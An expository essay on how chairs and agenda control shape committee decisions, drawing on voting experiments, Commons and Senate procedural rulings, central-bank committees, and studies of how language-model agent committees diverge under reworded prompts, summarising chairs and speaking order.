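The best-known study of agenda control began outside the laboratory, in a large flying club that had to choose how many aircraft to own and of which kinds. Charles Plott and Michael Levine were members. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and that members disagreed strongly about those. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance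 to shape the agenda, so they designed one to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club voted for it.

They had members vote between sets of options instead of single ones. The finance subcommittee's cycle shows how the outcome can then depend on which of two sensible-sounding questions the chair asks first. Suppose each member votes for the side that includes her favourite. If the chair first asks whether to pay the clinic anything at all, four of the five say yes, and full payment then beats half payment 3–2 with Fenn's support. If the chair first asks whether to pay in full, three of the five say no, and half payment then beats nothing 4–1.

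Members may also choose between sets in other ways. If each votes against the set that includes her least favourite option, the second pair and Fenn will refuse to pay anything, and the meeting ends there. Plott and Levine allowed for this by treating each member's decision rule as a random draw from several. Someone using their model therefore needs to know both what people want and how they are likely to simplify a choice.

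A single meeting can't show what the club would have bought under another agenda, so Plott and Levine ran laboratory groups. They concluded from the results that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". They thought that within some range of circumstances a person could control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but said they didn't yet know the limits of that range. Their article for lawyers, *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), is not independent support for this, because both articles came out of one working paper, Levine and Plott (1975).

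Those laboratory groups had very little chance to talk, whereas the officer's extra hour would be mostly talk. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) reports further experiments in which members could discuss the options freely. The agenda was still a predominant influence on what they chose.

### Committees with a Condorcet winner

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) tested whether groups find a Condorcet winner when nobody controls the meeting. Each five-member group had to choose a point on a blackboard. Every member had an ideal point and earned less the further the group's choice was from it. To propose a new point, a member raised a hand and waited for the experimenter to recognize them. If a majority agreed, the new point replaced the old one. Members could keep making proposals until a majority voted to adjourn.

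In one arrangement of the ideal points, one member's ideal point was a Condorcet winner. When payments were high, the groups' decisions were 4.8 units from it on average, on a map where the two most distant ideal points were about 146 units apart. When payments were low, the average distance was over 20 units. The Condorcet winner therefore predicts a committee's decision well when its members care about the result. The grants committee's members aren't paid according to what happens to the clinic, and if most of them are indifferent, the officer can expect a less predictable decision.

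Fiorina and Plott then moved one ideal point so that no Condorcet winner remained. In theory a series of majority votes could now lead almost anywhere, but the groups still finished close to the old winner. This fits Feld, Grofman and Miller's argument about the centre of the members' views, and it is encouraging for the officer if she is simulating an open meeting. But the experimenter in effect chaired these meetings, and he had no stake in the result.

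### When only one member can propose

In other experiments, a member of the group had some of the chair's powers. *Cooperative Game Models of the Influence of the Closed Rule* (1978), by Mark Isaac and Plott, begins with committees that leave the drafting of motions to a subcommittee and then ratify the result. According to the paper, the full committee might have decided quite differently, even with an extraordinary amount of time to debate. If that is right, sending the clinic question to the finance subcommittee could change the answer as well as delay it.

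In Isaac and Plott's experiments, groups of three chose among ten options, and one member could block amendments. Isaac and Plott predicted that each group would choose from the core, the set of options that no coalition with the power to decide would agree to leave. Under plain majority rule, a Condorcet winner is in the core. The core predicted choices better than the rival theories did, but McKelvey and Ordeshook, in *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core*, noted that some groups did not choose a core option and suggested that the chair's control over the procedure might be the reason.

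In *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) tried a similar rule on larger groups. They divided business students at the University of Chicago into about twenty committees of five and gave them the same map and ideal points that Fiorina and Plott had used. In some committees anyone could make proposals, while in others only a member called the convener could, though a majority still had to approve them.

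The students earned marks towards their course grade instead of money. To stop committee members from competing with each other, Kormendi and Plott compared each student with students in other committees who had the same ideal point. The top fifth got two extra marks and the next fifth got one.

A convener makes the core larger. Of any two points on the straight line between the Condorcet winner and the convener's ideal, a majority prefers the one nearer the Condorcet winner and the convener prefers the other. Replacing either point with the other requires the consent of both the majority and the convener, so any point on the line may survive, and the theory doesn't predict which one will.

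Two of the seven committees in which anyone could propose chose the Condorcet winner exactly, and the average distance from it was 2.2 units. The average rose to 10 units with a convener whose ideal was 47 units away, and to about 50 with one whose ideal was 131 units away. The choices of the committees with conveners were within 6 units of the predicted line on average, but were spread out along it. One of the eight committees with the more distant convener chose the Condorcet winner, and another ended up about 85 units from it. The officer would know from this that a chair with such a power was likely to pull the result towards his own view, but only roughly how far.

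These committees met without an experimenter in the room, and one adopted a motion that its convener had not voted for. Kormendi and Plott suspected that the members had misunderstood the convener's powers or that the convener had chosen to give up those powers. A program that enforced the written rule would not produce this outcome.

In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) used voting theory to design a system of subcommittees that would steer a group's decision, and found that their model predicted the group's choice very accurately. In their experiment, the designer decides which subcommittees exist and what each may do. A chair who refers one awkward question to an existing subcommittee has far fewer ways to steer the decision.

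Controlling the order of business doesn't always bring much power. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, had committees vote yes or no on a series of separate proposals and gave each member one bonus vote to add to any of them. A chair who set the order could use it to hint at which proposal he cared about most. Members mostly used their bonus vote on the proposal that mattered most to them, and the chair's control of the order made almost no difference to what people earned. Unlike full and half payment, separate proposals don't eliminate each other. If the grants committee has ten unrelated grants to approve and enough money for all of them, the officer can probably worry less about their order.

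### When one member can end the meeting

In *Stopping rules for majority voting*, Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018) repeated Fiorina and Plott's experiment with 49 groups of five at the University of Georgia and varied only how the meeting ended. Some groups voted on whether to adjourn. Others stopped after fifteen minutes. In the rest, only the member whose ideal point was furthest from the Condorcet winner could end the meeting. The instructions never called this member the chair, so that the others wouldn't defer to the title. A computer picked a proposer at random in each round, and nobody could speak. Each student got $5 for turning up and could earn up to $18 more.

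Robert's Rules wouldn't give Hale the power to refuse adjournment, but Dougherty and colleagues mention mayors who have had it over their city councils. Someone with this power can't propose anything out of turn or block a vote. But a majority that wants to finish needs her agreement, so in theory she can hold out for an outcome closer to her own ideal.

The 131-unit convener in the Chicago experiment and the member who could end the meeting in the Georgia experiment had the same ideal point on the same map, so the two can be roughly compared. The Georgia figures in the table are for the arrangement with a Condorcet winner.

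| Experiment | Special power | Groups | Average distance from the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kormendi and Plott | None | 7 | 2.2 |
| Kormendi and Plott | Distant member alone can propose | 8 | About 50 |
| Dougherty and colleagues | None; majority votes to adjourn | 8 | 7.7 |
| Dougherty and colleagues | None; meeting ends after 15 minutes | 9 | 22.6 (4.4 without one unusual group) |
| Dougherty and colleagues | Distant member alone can adjourn | 8 | 52.7 |

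The power to end the meeting moved the result about as far as the sole right to make proposals. The experiments differed in their students, rewards and other rules, so the similar effects may be a coincidence. Still, they suggest that how a simulated meeting ends deserves as much care as the chair's control over motions, though a designer might easily treat it as a technical detail.

### Going first

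The Georgia groups also provide some evidence on whether getting the floor first helps. It didn't help where the group voted on adjournment or stopped after fifteen minutes, and first proposers finished further from the group's choice, on average, than the other members. Where one member could end the meeting, first proposers finished about 27 units closer than the others.

Two groups show how this happened. In one, the member who could adjourn the meeting also proposed first. She proposed her own ideal point, a majority accepted it, and she adjourned. In the other, the member whose ideal point was the Condorcet winner went first and proposed a point near it. That passed too, and the member who could adjourn did so, perhaps because she feared the next vote would leave her worse off.

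So going first was valuable when the meeting might end before anyone could revise the first decision. This fits Baron and Ferejohn's model, where the meeting ends as soon as a proposal passes. In the clinic case, if Abbott wanted to propose an amendment instead of closing the debate, Young could still move her referral afterwards, so she would probably lose little by waiting.

The Georgia students couldn't speak, so these results concern the order of proposals, not the order of arguments. The results can't show whether the first or the last speaker would persuade Fenn more easily.

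### The same powers in different hands

The Georgia students who could end the meeting all had the same ideal point, pay scale and power, but they used that power very differently. Some adjourned after one round, while another kept her group going for 98. Across the groups, holding out longer didn't bring better results. One student got a proposal she liked in the first round, carried on in the hope of something better, and saw the group move away from her in the second. She kept the meeting going for 60 rounds in all. A member of her group complained afterwards that the experimenters should "pick a better E", the label for her position.

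The theory did worst in the arrangement without a Condorcet winner. It predicted that the groups would finish exactly at this member's ideal, but they finished 108 units away on average. Dougherty and colleagues couldn't predict what she would achieve even though they knew her preferences and powers exactly, which the officer will never know about Hale.

The other members were hard to predict as well. In theory, the first proposer in a fifteen-minute meeting should say nothing until the last few seconds and then propose his own ideal, which the others should accept because it is better for them than no agreement. Only one student tried this. Three of the other four voted him down, and one of them called letting him win "utterly repulsive". At least two of the three would have earned more by accepting, but only about 60 cents more. People may be less willing to punish such a manoeuvre when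 a clinic's funding is at stake. If they aren't, a simulation whose chair exploits every advantage in the rules will need other members who can reject a proposal out of anger, even when accepting it would benefit them.

These experiments show that procedure can change a decision when preferences stay fixed, but they hardly test whether someone could predict a particular chair's judgement. The experimenters wrote down exactly what each chair could do, so no student had to decide whether a proposal was germane or a motion dilatory. Hale's colleague has watched him for nine years, but each Georgia student chaired only one short meeting, so nobody could learn whether the student who held out for 98 rounds would do so again.

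## How real chairs have used their discretion

Speakers of the House of Commons usually preside for years, and Hansard prints what they say from the chair. An outsider can therefore check whether someone who knew the rules, the precedents and the chair could have predicted a ruling, which the Georgia experiment couldn't test. John Bercow was Speaker from 2009 to 2019. In his last year, the House was split over Brexit, the government had no majority of its own, and a procedural choice could determine what members got to vote on.

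### What "forthwith" meant

In December 2018 the House adopted a timetable for debating Theresa May's withdrawal deal with the European Union. Only a minister could propose a change to the timetable, and the Speaker had to put any proposal to the vote "forthwith". The government proposed a change on 9 January 2019. Dominic Grieve, a Conservative who disagreed with his government over Brexit, wanted to amend the proposal so that ministers would have three sitting days to come back with a plan if the House rejected the deal.

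Members with long experience expected the Speaker to refuse. Evans (2024), in *What was the problem with House of Commons Standing Orders*, traces the word "forthwith" to emergency rules that a Speaker drew up in 1881 to stop Irish members from blocking business. Under those rules, when a vote had to be taken forthwith, "no amendment, adjournment or debate" was allowed. Only some later standing orders repeated this explanation, and in 1971 the House removed it from all of them on the ground that everyone knew what "forthwith" meant.

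The night before the vote, the Conservative Peter Bone asked the Commons clerks about tabling an amendment of his own. According to Hansard's *Points of Order* (2019), they told him it would be totally out of order. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said clerks had been giving him the same answer since the Maastricht debates of the 1990s.

Bercow selected Grieve's amendment anyway. He took "forthwith" to rule out debate, and pointed out that the order did not expressly forbid amendments. Another Conservative, Mark Francois, objected that only ministers could propose changes. Bercow answered that the restriction applied to motions and an amendment was not a motion, which Francois called "utter sophistry". The House passed the amendment by 308 votes to 297.

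Bercow's reading is possible if one takes the words of the order alone, but it is much harder to defend if one reads them alongside the previous century's practice, as the clerks did. The clerks' advice to Bone was about as good a forecast as anyone could have obtained, but it was wrong. The ruling didn't make later rulings much easier to predict. When Duncan Smith asked whether backbenchers could now amend any "forthwith" motion, Bercow said he would reflect on it and that it would seem sensible to consider each case on its merits. He added that precedent "does not completely bind", since otherwise procedure would never change.

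### A motion the House had already rejected

Ten weeks later, Bercow relied on a convention dating from 1604. The House had rejected May's deal by 230 votes in January and by 149 on 12 March, and ministers seemed ready to try a third time. *Erskine May* bars a motion that is the same in substance as one the House has already decided in that session, and leaves the chair to judge whether it is the same. Hansard's *Speaker's Statement* (2019) records that Bercow had allowed the second vote because the government had obtained legal changes and published three new documents. He now ruled that a third vote would need another change of substance. Hilary Benn, who chaired the committee on Brexit, asked whether that meant a further agreement with the EU, and Bercow said that in all likelihood it did.

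Bercow upheld this convention, although he had set one aside in January. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a Conservative who had often quoted precedent to him, welcomed the change as a sinner's repentance. Bercow replied that whether to follow precedent depended on the circumstances, for example on whether departing from it would let the House express an opinion it might otherwise be denied. Both decisions fit that principle, because Grieve's amendment gave members a vote they would not have had, while the government wanted a third vote on something they had rejected twice.

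But the principle didn't settle what counted as a new motion. On 29 March the government brought back the withdrawal agreement without the political declaration that had accompanied it. The text of the agreement was the same, yet Bercow accepted the motion as new. The House rejected it by 58 votes.

### An amendment with 127 signatures

Bercow had voted to remain in the EU, and his critics believed he ruled to suit his opinions. If they were right, someone simulating him would need to know little about him beyond those opinions.

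The best evidence for their theory comes from 14 March 2019, when the House debated a delay to Brexit. Amendment (b), which opposed a second referendum, had 127 signatures, more than any other amendment. Its signatories came from three parties and included 13 Labour members. Bercow didn't select it, but he did select amendment (h), which asked for a delay long enough to hold a second referendum.

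Hansard (2019) records Francois's complaint that amendment (b) met the tests Bercow had often described: whether the House wanted to decide the question, how many members had signed, and how widely support was spread. Bercow replied that numbers were only one factor. Rees-Mogg then quoted *Erskine May*, under which the chair should avoid overlapping amendments and, where several deal with the same point, choose "the more effective and the better drafted". A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that Bercow would select only one of the two referendum amendments, but she couldn't have worked out which from the tests, because they have no weights.

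When Rees-Mogg also asked for an updated version of a memorandum on selection that an earlier Speaker, Horace King, had written in the 1960s, Bercow offered to discuss it over a mug of tea. King's principles make some choices predictable. For instance, the Speaker selects every government amendment and usually passes over amendments that a committee has already voted down. But Hansard (1978) shows how a Speaker could avoid applying the second principle. A member protested that an amendment would repeat a debate that had already taken almost four hours. The Speaker, who called his power "wholly discretionary", answered that the amendment's words came from the original bill, so the committee had not rejected it as an amendment.

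Some of Bercow's other choices don't fit the critics' theory. In 2013 he selected an extra amendment that let Conservative backbenchers press for the referendum that led to Brexit. On 13 March 2019 he allowed a vote on an amendment that Francois badly wanted, though it arguably conflicted with an earlier decision. In October 2019 he passed over a Liberal Democrat amendment calling for a second referendum (Hardinges, 2019, *John Bercow rejects People's Vote amendment to Queen's Speech*).

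A better description might be that Bercow liked to give backbenchers votes that the government wanted to avoid. This fits 2013 and January 2019, but it doesn't explain 14 March, when backbenchers had written both referendum amendments. It was also devised after the event. Hale's colleague would deserve more confidence if she had written down her predictions before each meeting and somebody had checked them.

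The choice on 14 March may not have changed what the House decided. Caroline Flint, a Labour opponent of a second referendum, welcomed the selection because it let members vote the idea down, which they did by 334 to 85. But most Labour members abstained, and nobody knows how they would have voted on amendment (b), which would have rejected a referendum outright.

### The Gaza debate

Lindsay Hoyle succeeded Bercow in November 2019. One member later recalled supporting him in the hope of a fresh start, with no meddling with the House's conventions. In January 2020 Hoyle asked the Clerk of the House, its senior adviser on procedure, to put on record any of his decisions that the Clerk thought broke with long-established conventions. A forecaster who knew this would have expected Hoyle to follow those conventions.

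On 21 February 2024 the Scottish National Party (SNP) used one of the few days each year when an opposition party chooses the subject of debate to move a motion calling for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza. The government and Labour each tabled an amendment. Under Standing Order No. 31, once a minister has moved the government's amendment, members vote first on the opposition party's own words and then, if those fail, on the government's. PoliticsHome's *Why parliamentary procedure matters* describes a long-established convention that the Speaker would select only government amendments on these days.

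Hoyle selected both amendments and called Labour to move its own first. He planned to let members vote on Labour's text, then on the SNP's if Labour's failed, and then on the government's if both failed (Hansard, *Ceasefire in Gaza*, 2024). He said he wanted the House to have the widest possible range of options.

The Clerk, Tom Goldsmith, wrote in a letter released that day that this departed from convention (House of Commons, 2024). He accepted that no standing order specifically ruled it out, and that the Speaker had complete discretion over whom to call. He had found two occasions in about 25 years when one opposition party had amended another's motion on such a day, but the government had not tabled an amendment on either. He also warned that the House might never get to vote on the SNP's words.

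He was right about that. The government withdrew its amendment, leaving only Labour's. The chair of the Procedure Committee asked why the House was not returning to the usual order, with the SNP's words first. The Deputy Speaker, who had taken over the chair, replied that the same standing order required her to take Labour's amendment first. Hansard (2024) records that the House agreed to the amendment without a recorded vote, after SNP members and many Conservatives had walked out, and that the amendment replaced the whole text of the SNP's motion. Hoyle apologised that evening and said he had also been very concerned about the security of members. UK Parliament's *Referral of matters of 21 February 2024 to the Committee of Privileges* (2024) shows that 69 members signed a motion calling his decision contrary to precedent.

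The choice probably changed what the House resolved. Under the usual order, members would not have voted on Labour's text, and a government with a majority could normally expect to defeat the SNP's motion and pass its own amendment. Labour members claimed that the government didn't have the votes that night, so that outcome isn't certain. The resolution didn't bind the government.

Evans points out that Hoyle could have avoided the problem by following Bercow's 2019 interpretation of "forthwith". The obvious solution was to vote on the SNP's words, then Labour's, then the government's, but the standing order required the vote on the government's amendment to follow "forthwith". Bercow's interpretation would have let Hoyle fit Labour's amendment in between. The ruling was only five years old, but Hoyle, Bercow's successor, planned the votes without taking it into account. A simulation in which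 every ruling binds later chairs would not have reproduced his plan.

### A vote that the Speaker "must" hold

Chairs sometimes use discretion even where standing orders seem to leave them none. On 9 June 2025 the House ran out of time on a planning bill. Under Standing Order No. 83E, the Speaker "must" then put the question on any new clause "selected by the Speaker for separate decision". New clause 82 had more than 70 signatures and was on the list for a separate vote. Its author, Tom Hayes, had indicated outside the Chamber that he wouldn't press it. The chair moved on without mentioning the clause, although another signatory wanted a vote.

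The next day Paul Holmes, a Conservative, objected that another signatory could normally take over. Hansard's *Point of Order* (2025) records the Deputy Speaker's reply that the list was only provisional, that the chair often changed it when the lead signatory dropped out, and that nobody had moved the clause, so there was nothing for the House to withdraw. She said that nothing irregular or unusual had happened.

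Holmes had some support from recent history. In March 2019 the Conservative Caroline Spelman decided not to press her amendment, but Bercow let other signatories put it to the vote, and it passed. He explained the next day that another signatory would normally have that right. The cases aren't identical, because Spelman's amendment was to a motion and Hayes's clause was to a bill. But a programmer could easily have written "must" into the simulation as a fixed step and held a vote that the real House never had. The Deputy Speaker denied that the selection was final, not that the chair had to put selected clauses to the vote.

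### When members overrule the chair

Members of the US House can appeal a germaneness ruling, but the Congressional Research Service found no successful appeals in more than half a century. It counted 17 appeals in 2017 and 2018, of which the House tabled 16 and rejected one by voice vote. It found none between late November 2019 and October 2025.

The briefing gives two explanations. The Speaker follows the House Parliamentarian, who follows published precedents, so people rarely doubt that a ruling is correct. Most of the majority party will also back a chair from their own party. So someone simulating the House can let the ruling stand. The majority can still avoid a ruling it dislikes by adopting a special rule beforehand that waives the objection.

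Senators don't often overturn rulings either, but they have sometimes done so to change what a rule means. In 2013, Senate rules required a three-fifths majority to end debate on a nomination. Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, raised a point of order claiming that a simple majority was enough for all nominations except those to the Supreme Court. The chair ruled against him, as the text required. Reid appealed, and a simple majority overturned the ruling. That vote set a precedent for how the rule would be applied, though its text stayed the same.

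| Year | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Amendments that only stated an opinion did not have to be germane to a spending bill | They had to be germane |
| 2013 | Ending debate on a nomination took three-fifths | A simple majority, except for the Supreme Court |
| 2017 | Ending debate on a Supreme Court nomination took three-fifths | A simple majority |
| 2019 (two votes) | Up to 30 more hours on a nomination after a vote to end debate | Two hours for many lower posts |
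| 2025 | A separate vote on each nominee | One vote on a group, for many posts below the cabinet |

The Congressional Research Service (2018) is the source for the 2000 change. Ballotpedia's *Senate Republicans invoke nuclear option to change nomination rules* reports that the September 2025 vote was 53–45, along party lines. Senators were still using the new procedure the following spring, when the Senate Press Gallery's *Wednesday, May 13, 2026* (2026) listed a vote on taking up another group.

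In 2013 the chair's ruling was predictable. Reid needed an adverse ruling to appeal, so his plan depended on the chair following the text. A simulated chair who applied the rules perfectly would have made the same ruling, but a simulation that ended there would have got the result wrong, because the ruling was overturned on appeal.

In May 2025, Senate Republicans wanted to cancel federal waivers that allowed California to set its own vehicle emissions standards. The Congressional Review Act lets a simple majority cancel an agency's rules, but the Senate Parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had advised that the waivers weren't rules. Roll Call's *Senate sidesteps parliamentarian, widens reach of CRA* (2025) describes how the majority leader, John Thune, led his party through a series of points of order, appeals and motions to table that got around her advice. WBHM's *Senate overrules parliamentarian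 and votes to undo California EV rule* calls disregarding such advice extremely rare. Chuck Schumer, the minority leader, warned that a majority could now use the act against almost any agency policy. Incumbent's *Motion to Proceed to S.J. Res. 209* (2026) records a 51–48 vote in December 2026 to take up a resolution against another federal decision on California's standards, this time for ships in port.

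That summer, in the debate on the Republicans' tax bill, the chair ruled that Lindsey Graham, the Budget Committee's chairman, could set the baseline for measuring the bill's cost. Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, protested that no chair had ever used such a power on a bill of this kind. The Hill reports that his appeal failed on a party-line vote of 53–47.

In all these Senate disputes from 2013 on, counting the majority party's votes would have predicted the result better than reading the precedents. The grants committee has no parties, so the officer would have to judge whether four of its seven members want something badly enough to vote for an interpretation that plainly contradicts the rule.

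### Conventions that tie the chair's hands

Bercow was easy to predict when a strong convention covered the case. On 3 April 2019 the House split 310–310 on an amendment that would have given members another day to vote on alternatives to May's deal. A Speaker votes only to break a tie, and since the 1860s Speakers have followed principles set out by Speaker John Evelyn Denison. They vote to keep a question open if the House can discuss it further, and otherwise vote against a change that lacks a majority. Bercow voted no, and the amendment failed. If he had been voting to help backbenchers against the government, or to help opponents of Brexit, he would have voted yes.

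Within a few months, and on the same subject, the same chair overrode a settled reading of "forthwith" but followed Denison's rule exactly. Denison's rule has few unclear cases, and a Speaker who broke it would openly be making the House's decision for it. The officer could look for such conventions in her own committee. If Hale never votes when there is a tie, for example, she can predict what he would do in one without knowing what he thinks of the clinic.

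The US Senate's rule is that the first senator to speak up gets the floor, and a convention settles most of the cases this rule leaves open. Since the 1930s, when several senators seek the floor together, the majority leader has had priority, followed by the minority leader. A simulation therefore rarely needs to invent who spoke first if a leader wants the floor. This priority also helps a leader like Thune move a long series of motions in his planned order.

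The Commons settles some contests by lot. Each session it holds a ballot to choose twenty backbenchers, who get first claim on the time set aside for members' own bills. That takes the choice away from the Speaker, though a simulation would still have to make up the result of the draw.

During the pandemic the Commons also published call lists, which told members in advance who would speak and in what order. Some members wanted them back, including people with disabilities or caring responsibilities. Beyond the Vote's *4th Report* (2026), a summary of the Procedure Committee's inquiry, quotes Claire Hanna, who leads a small Northern Irish party, on having to sit through a debate of three or four hours because small parties are called so late. The committee still advised against bringing the lists back in February 2026, and the government agreed.

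Hansard's *Monday 9th February 2026* (2026) gives the committee's reasons against bringing back the lists. Debates had felt flatter with them, and they "would inevitably limit" the Speaker's discretion, which members trusted. Members can still ask the chair privately whether and when they are likely to speak. In the same exchange, Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party said that he was nearly always called last and that he had welcomed being fourth from the end earlier that day.

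Shannon's remark suggests that recognition in the Commons is fairly predictable even without a list. But the House has considered fixing the order of speakers and decided against it, so a simulator who gives the Speaker a fixed list to make the program easier to run is not simulating the House's actual procedure.

### Rulings that nobody disputes

Most of these cases are in the record because someone objected, and people object mainly when a ruling surprises them. A record selected this way would make any chair look unpredictable. Goldsmith's letter exists only because Hoyle had asked the Clerk to write when the Clerk thought a decision broke with convention, so there is no such letter for the days when the Speaker did what everyone expected.

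A rule can also work for decades without producing any rulings. Bercow noted that no Speaker had needed to enforce the convention on repeated motions since 1920, which he attributed to general compliance. Clerks turned away repeat bills before they reached the House. In January 2019 Bone asked the clerks about an amendment, and he dropped it when they said no. That exchange would have left no trace either if Bercow had ruled as the clerks expected. A simulated member therefore needs some idea of what the chair would allow, because that affects what she tries to propose.

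A choice can go undisputed, though, even when the rules didn't settle it. Members of the Commons rarely gain anything by complaining about the Speaker's choice of who speaks next. In the case of new clause 82, the Deputy Speaker said that chairs often changed the list of votes during a debate. Most of those changes presumably passed without comment, but another chair might have made different ones.

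Studying interest-rate committees avoids some of this, because they announce a decision after every meeting, including uneventful ones. *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) compares four models of how such a committee decides, using decisions by the central banks of Canada, England, Sweden and the United States, and by the European Central Bank. In the first model, the chair dictates the rate. In the second, the chair proposes a rate and the members can only accept it or keep the current one. In the third, the committee adopts the median member's preferred rate, as simple majority voting would imply. The fourth requires a supermajority to change the rate.

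The supermajority model, which the paper calls consensus, fitted the decisions best at all five banks, even though most of them formally decide by simple majority. This is better evidence about ordinary meetings than disputes in the Commons, and it counts against simulating every chair as a dictator or as someone who controls the agenda. But it doesn't show that the chairs had little influence, because a governor who persuades colleagues before the meeting would leave the same record of broad agreement as one who waits to find out what they think.

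If the grants committee works the same way, the officer may have been counting votes wrongly. Four of the seven members would vote to pay the clinic in full, which is enough under the rules. But a chair who doesn't like to settle things by one vote might let the discussion continue until a fifth member agreed, or until the hour ran out and the clinic got nothing.

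## Experiments with simulated committees

Researchers can rerun a simulated meeting as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun the House of Commons debate on its Gaza motion with Bercow in the chair instead of Hoyle. They use copies of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to play the members, and call each copy an agent. A program gives each agent a description of one member and the discussion so far, then prompts it for the next speech or vote.

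The grants officer could build her committee this way and simulate the extra hour a hundred times. Even if the committee reached the same decision every time, that would not necessarily answer her question.

### Identical runs and reworded questions

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) simulated committees of five agents, which discussed a policy question with three options for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read the question and up to 15 earlier arguments, wrote its own argument, and scored how strongly it favoured each option. The twelve questions covered subjects such as immigration, health care and free speech.

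For the strictest test, the researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single graphics processor and removed every source of randomness, so that repeating a run gave exactly the same transcript. They then made 19 new versions of each question, ten rephrased by an AI and nine with only the formatting changed, and checked by hand that each version kept the same facts, numbers and options. The new wording often changed the committee's decision.

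They measure this with decision fragility, which is one minus the share of runs that reach the most common decision. Suppose the officer words the clinic question in 20 ways, and the simulated committee pays in full in 8 runs, pays half in 7 and refers the question in 5. Paying in full is the most common decision, with a share of 0.4, so the fragility is 0.6. With three options and 20 runs, fragility can't be higher than 0.65.

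A second measure, λ, describes how quickly the runs drift apart. For each run, the researchers average the five agents' preferences in every round, which gives three numbers per round. They calculate D(t), the average distance between the runs at round t, and fit a straight line to its logarithm from round 3 to round 20. The slope of that line is λ. If λ is positive, the distance grows roughly as D(3) × e^(λ(t−3)).

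For example, suppose that at round 3 the average support in one run of the clinic simulation is 50 per cent for full payment, 30 for half and 20 for referral, and in another run it is 48, 32 and 20. The distance between the runs is about 0.028. With a λ of 0.054, it would grow to about 0.071 by round 20. If the first run hadn't moved, the second might then be at 45, 35 and 20. A difference of that size could change a close decision, but not a lopsided one.

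When the questions were reworded, λ was positive for nearly all twelve questions. Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the committees are mathematically chaotic. They also compared the committees with agents who each gave a single judgement without discussion. Those judgements varied with the wording too, but often less, so discussion seems to have enlarged existing differences.

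These committees were deterministic but unstable. The same version of the officer's question always produced the same transcript, but the result could change from one version to another. If she had run only one of the twenty versions, even a hundred times, she would have learned nothing about the results for the other nineteen.

### A Chair who sums up

A second set of experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that the researchers accessed over the internet. They set its temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to zero. Runs with identical settings still diverged, although many users expect a temperature of zero to make the output repeatable.

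In some committees, the agents had roles called Chair, Welfare, Rights, Equity and Security. On one of the health questions, λ was 0.022 without roles and 0.054 with them. At those rates, the distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 without roles and 2.5-fold with them. Removing the Chair role reduced λ the most, while removing any other role had little effect or increased it. Shimao and colleagues then tested the Chair's effect on four more questions. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all five, but the evidence was strong on only two.

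The Chair in these experiments synthesised the discussion and didn't rule on procedure. It never had to choose between Abbott and Young or decide whether an amendment was germane. The result is therefore evidence about how summing up, which real chairs also do, affects the predictability of a simulated committee. If Hale tells the committee that "most of us seem happy to pay", every later speaker starts from that sentence, including those who were undecided.

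Another of their results fits this explanation. When agents could see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, λ fell on all four questions tested. Agents who keep reusing earlier arguments seem to carry small differences forward, and a summary reuses several arguments at once.

The officer can't remove roles, because her committee has a chair. She also can't limit members' memory to the last three speeches, because they would forget more than half of a seven-person round. It isn't clear that roles always make things worse. In committees that mixed models from several companies, λ was lower with roles (0.052) than without them (0.095).

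### Near-ties in the text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every possible next token, and a deterministic program can take the one with the highest score. Sometimes the two highest scores are very close. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested whether these near-ties are where a committee's discussion can change course.

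The researchers recorded a five-agent discussion of three ways to pay for universal health care, again with Qwen2.5-7B. They then returned to selected tokens, perturbed the model's internal state by varying amounts, and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the top two candidate tokens had close scores, and in none of 2,560 where the scores were far apart. The largest perturbations were as big as the internal state itself. With the two largest sizes excluded, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials at the near-ties and in none at the other positions.

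The researchers picked 15 of the changed texts and let the committee continue from each to the end. All 15 discussions stayed different in wording, but the agents' preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the decision changed in three of those. The other agents evidently ignored or absorbed most of the changes. The officer can't use these figures to estimate how often her own simulation would go wrong, because the researchers imposed the pushes and chose which cases to follow. The results show that a change to one agent's wording can alter the committee's decision.

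The clinic case may contain a near-tie of this kind. Suppose the program prompts the simulated Hale to choose whom to recognize, and the model scores "Abbott" slightly above "Young". A deterministic program will return Abbott on every run, so the officer would see the same output as if Hale strongly preferred Abbott.

### Who speaks first

The Georgia students couldn't talk, so their experiment left open whether the order of arguments matters. Simulated debates give some evidence on this, at least for language models. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. The three models answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds, speaking in a fixed order, and a majority of their final answers decided the result. They tested ten pairs of models on 798 questions.

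Xu and colleagues had also asked each model to answer alone, so they could pick out the questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed and the group ended up with one side's answer. On those questions, the strong model's answer won 79.8 per cent of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8 per cent when it spoke last. The order had a smaller effect on how often the groups were right. They gave the correct answer 68.8 per cent of the time when the strong model went first and 66.4 per cent when it went last.

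By that measure, a chair who called on the best-informed member first would help the group. The clinic question has no correct answer to check against, so the officer couldn't tell whether the first speaker had helped the committee or only influenced its decision.

The agents' descriptions also mattered. When the strong model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its success rate in disagreements by about 10 percentage points, and telling it to be more agreeable lowered the rate by 11. The difference between the two descriptions was about as large as the effect of speaking order. If the officer describes Young as easy-going, she may cancel out any advantage Young gets from being recognized first.

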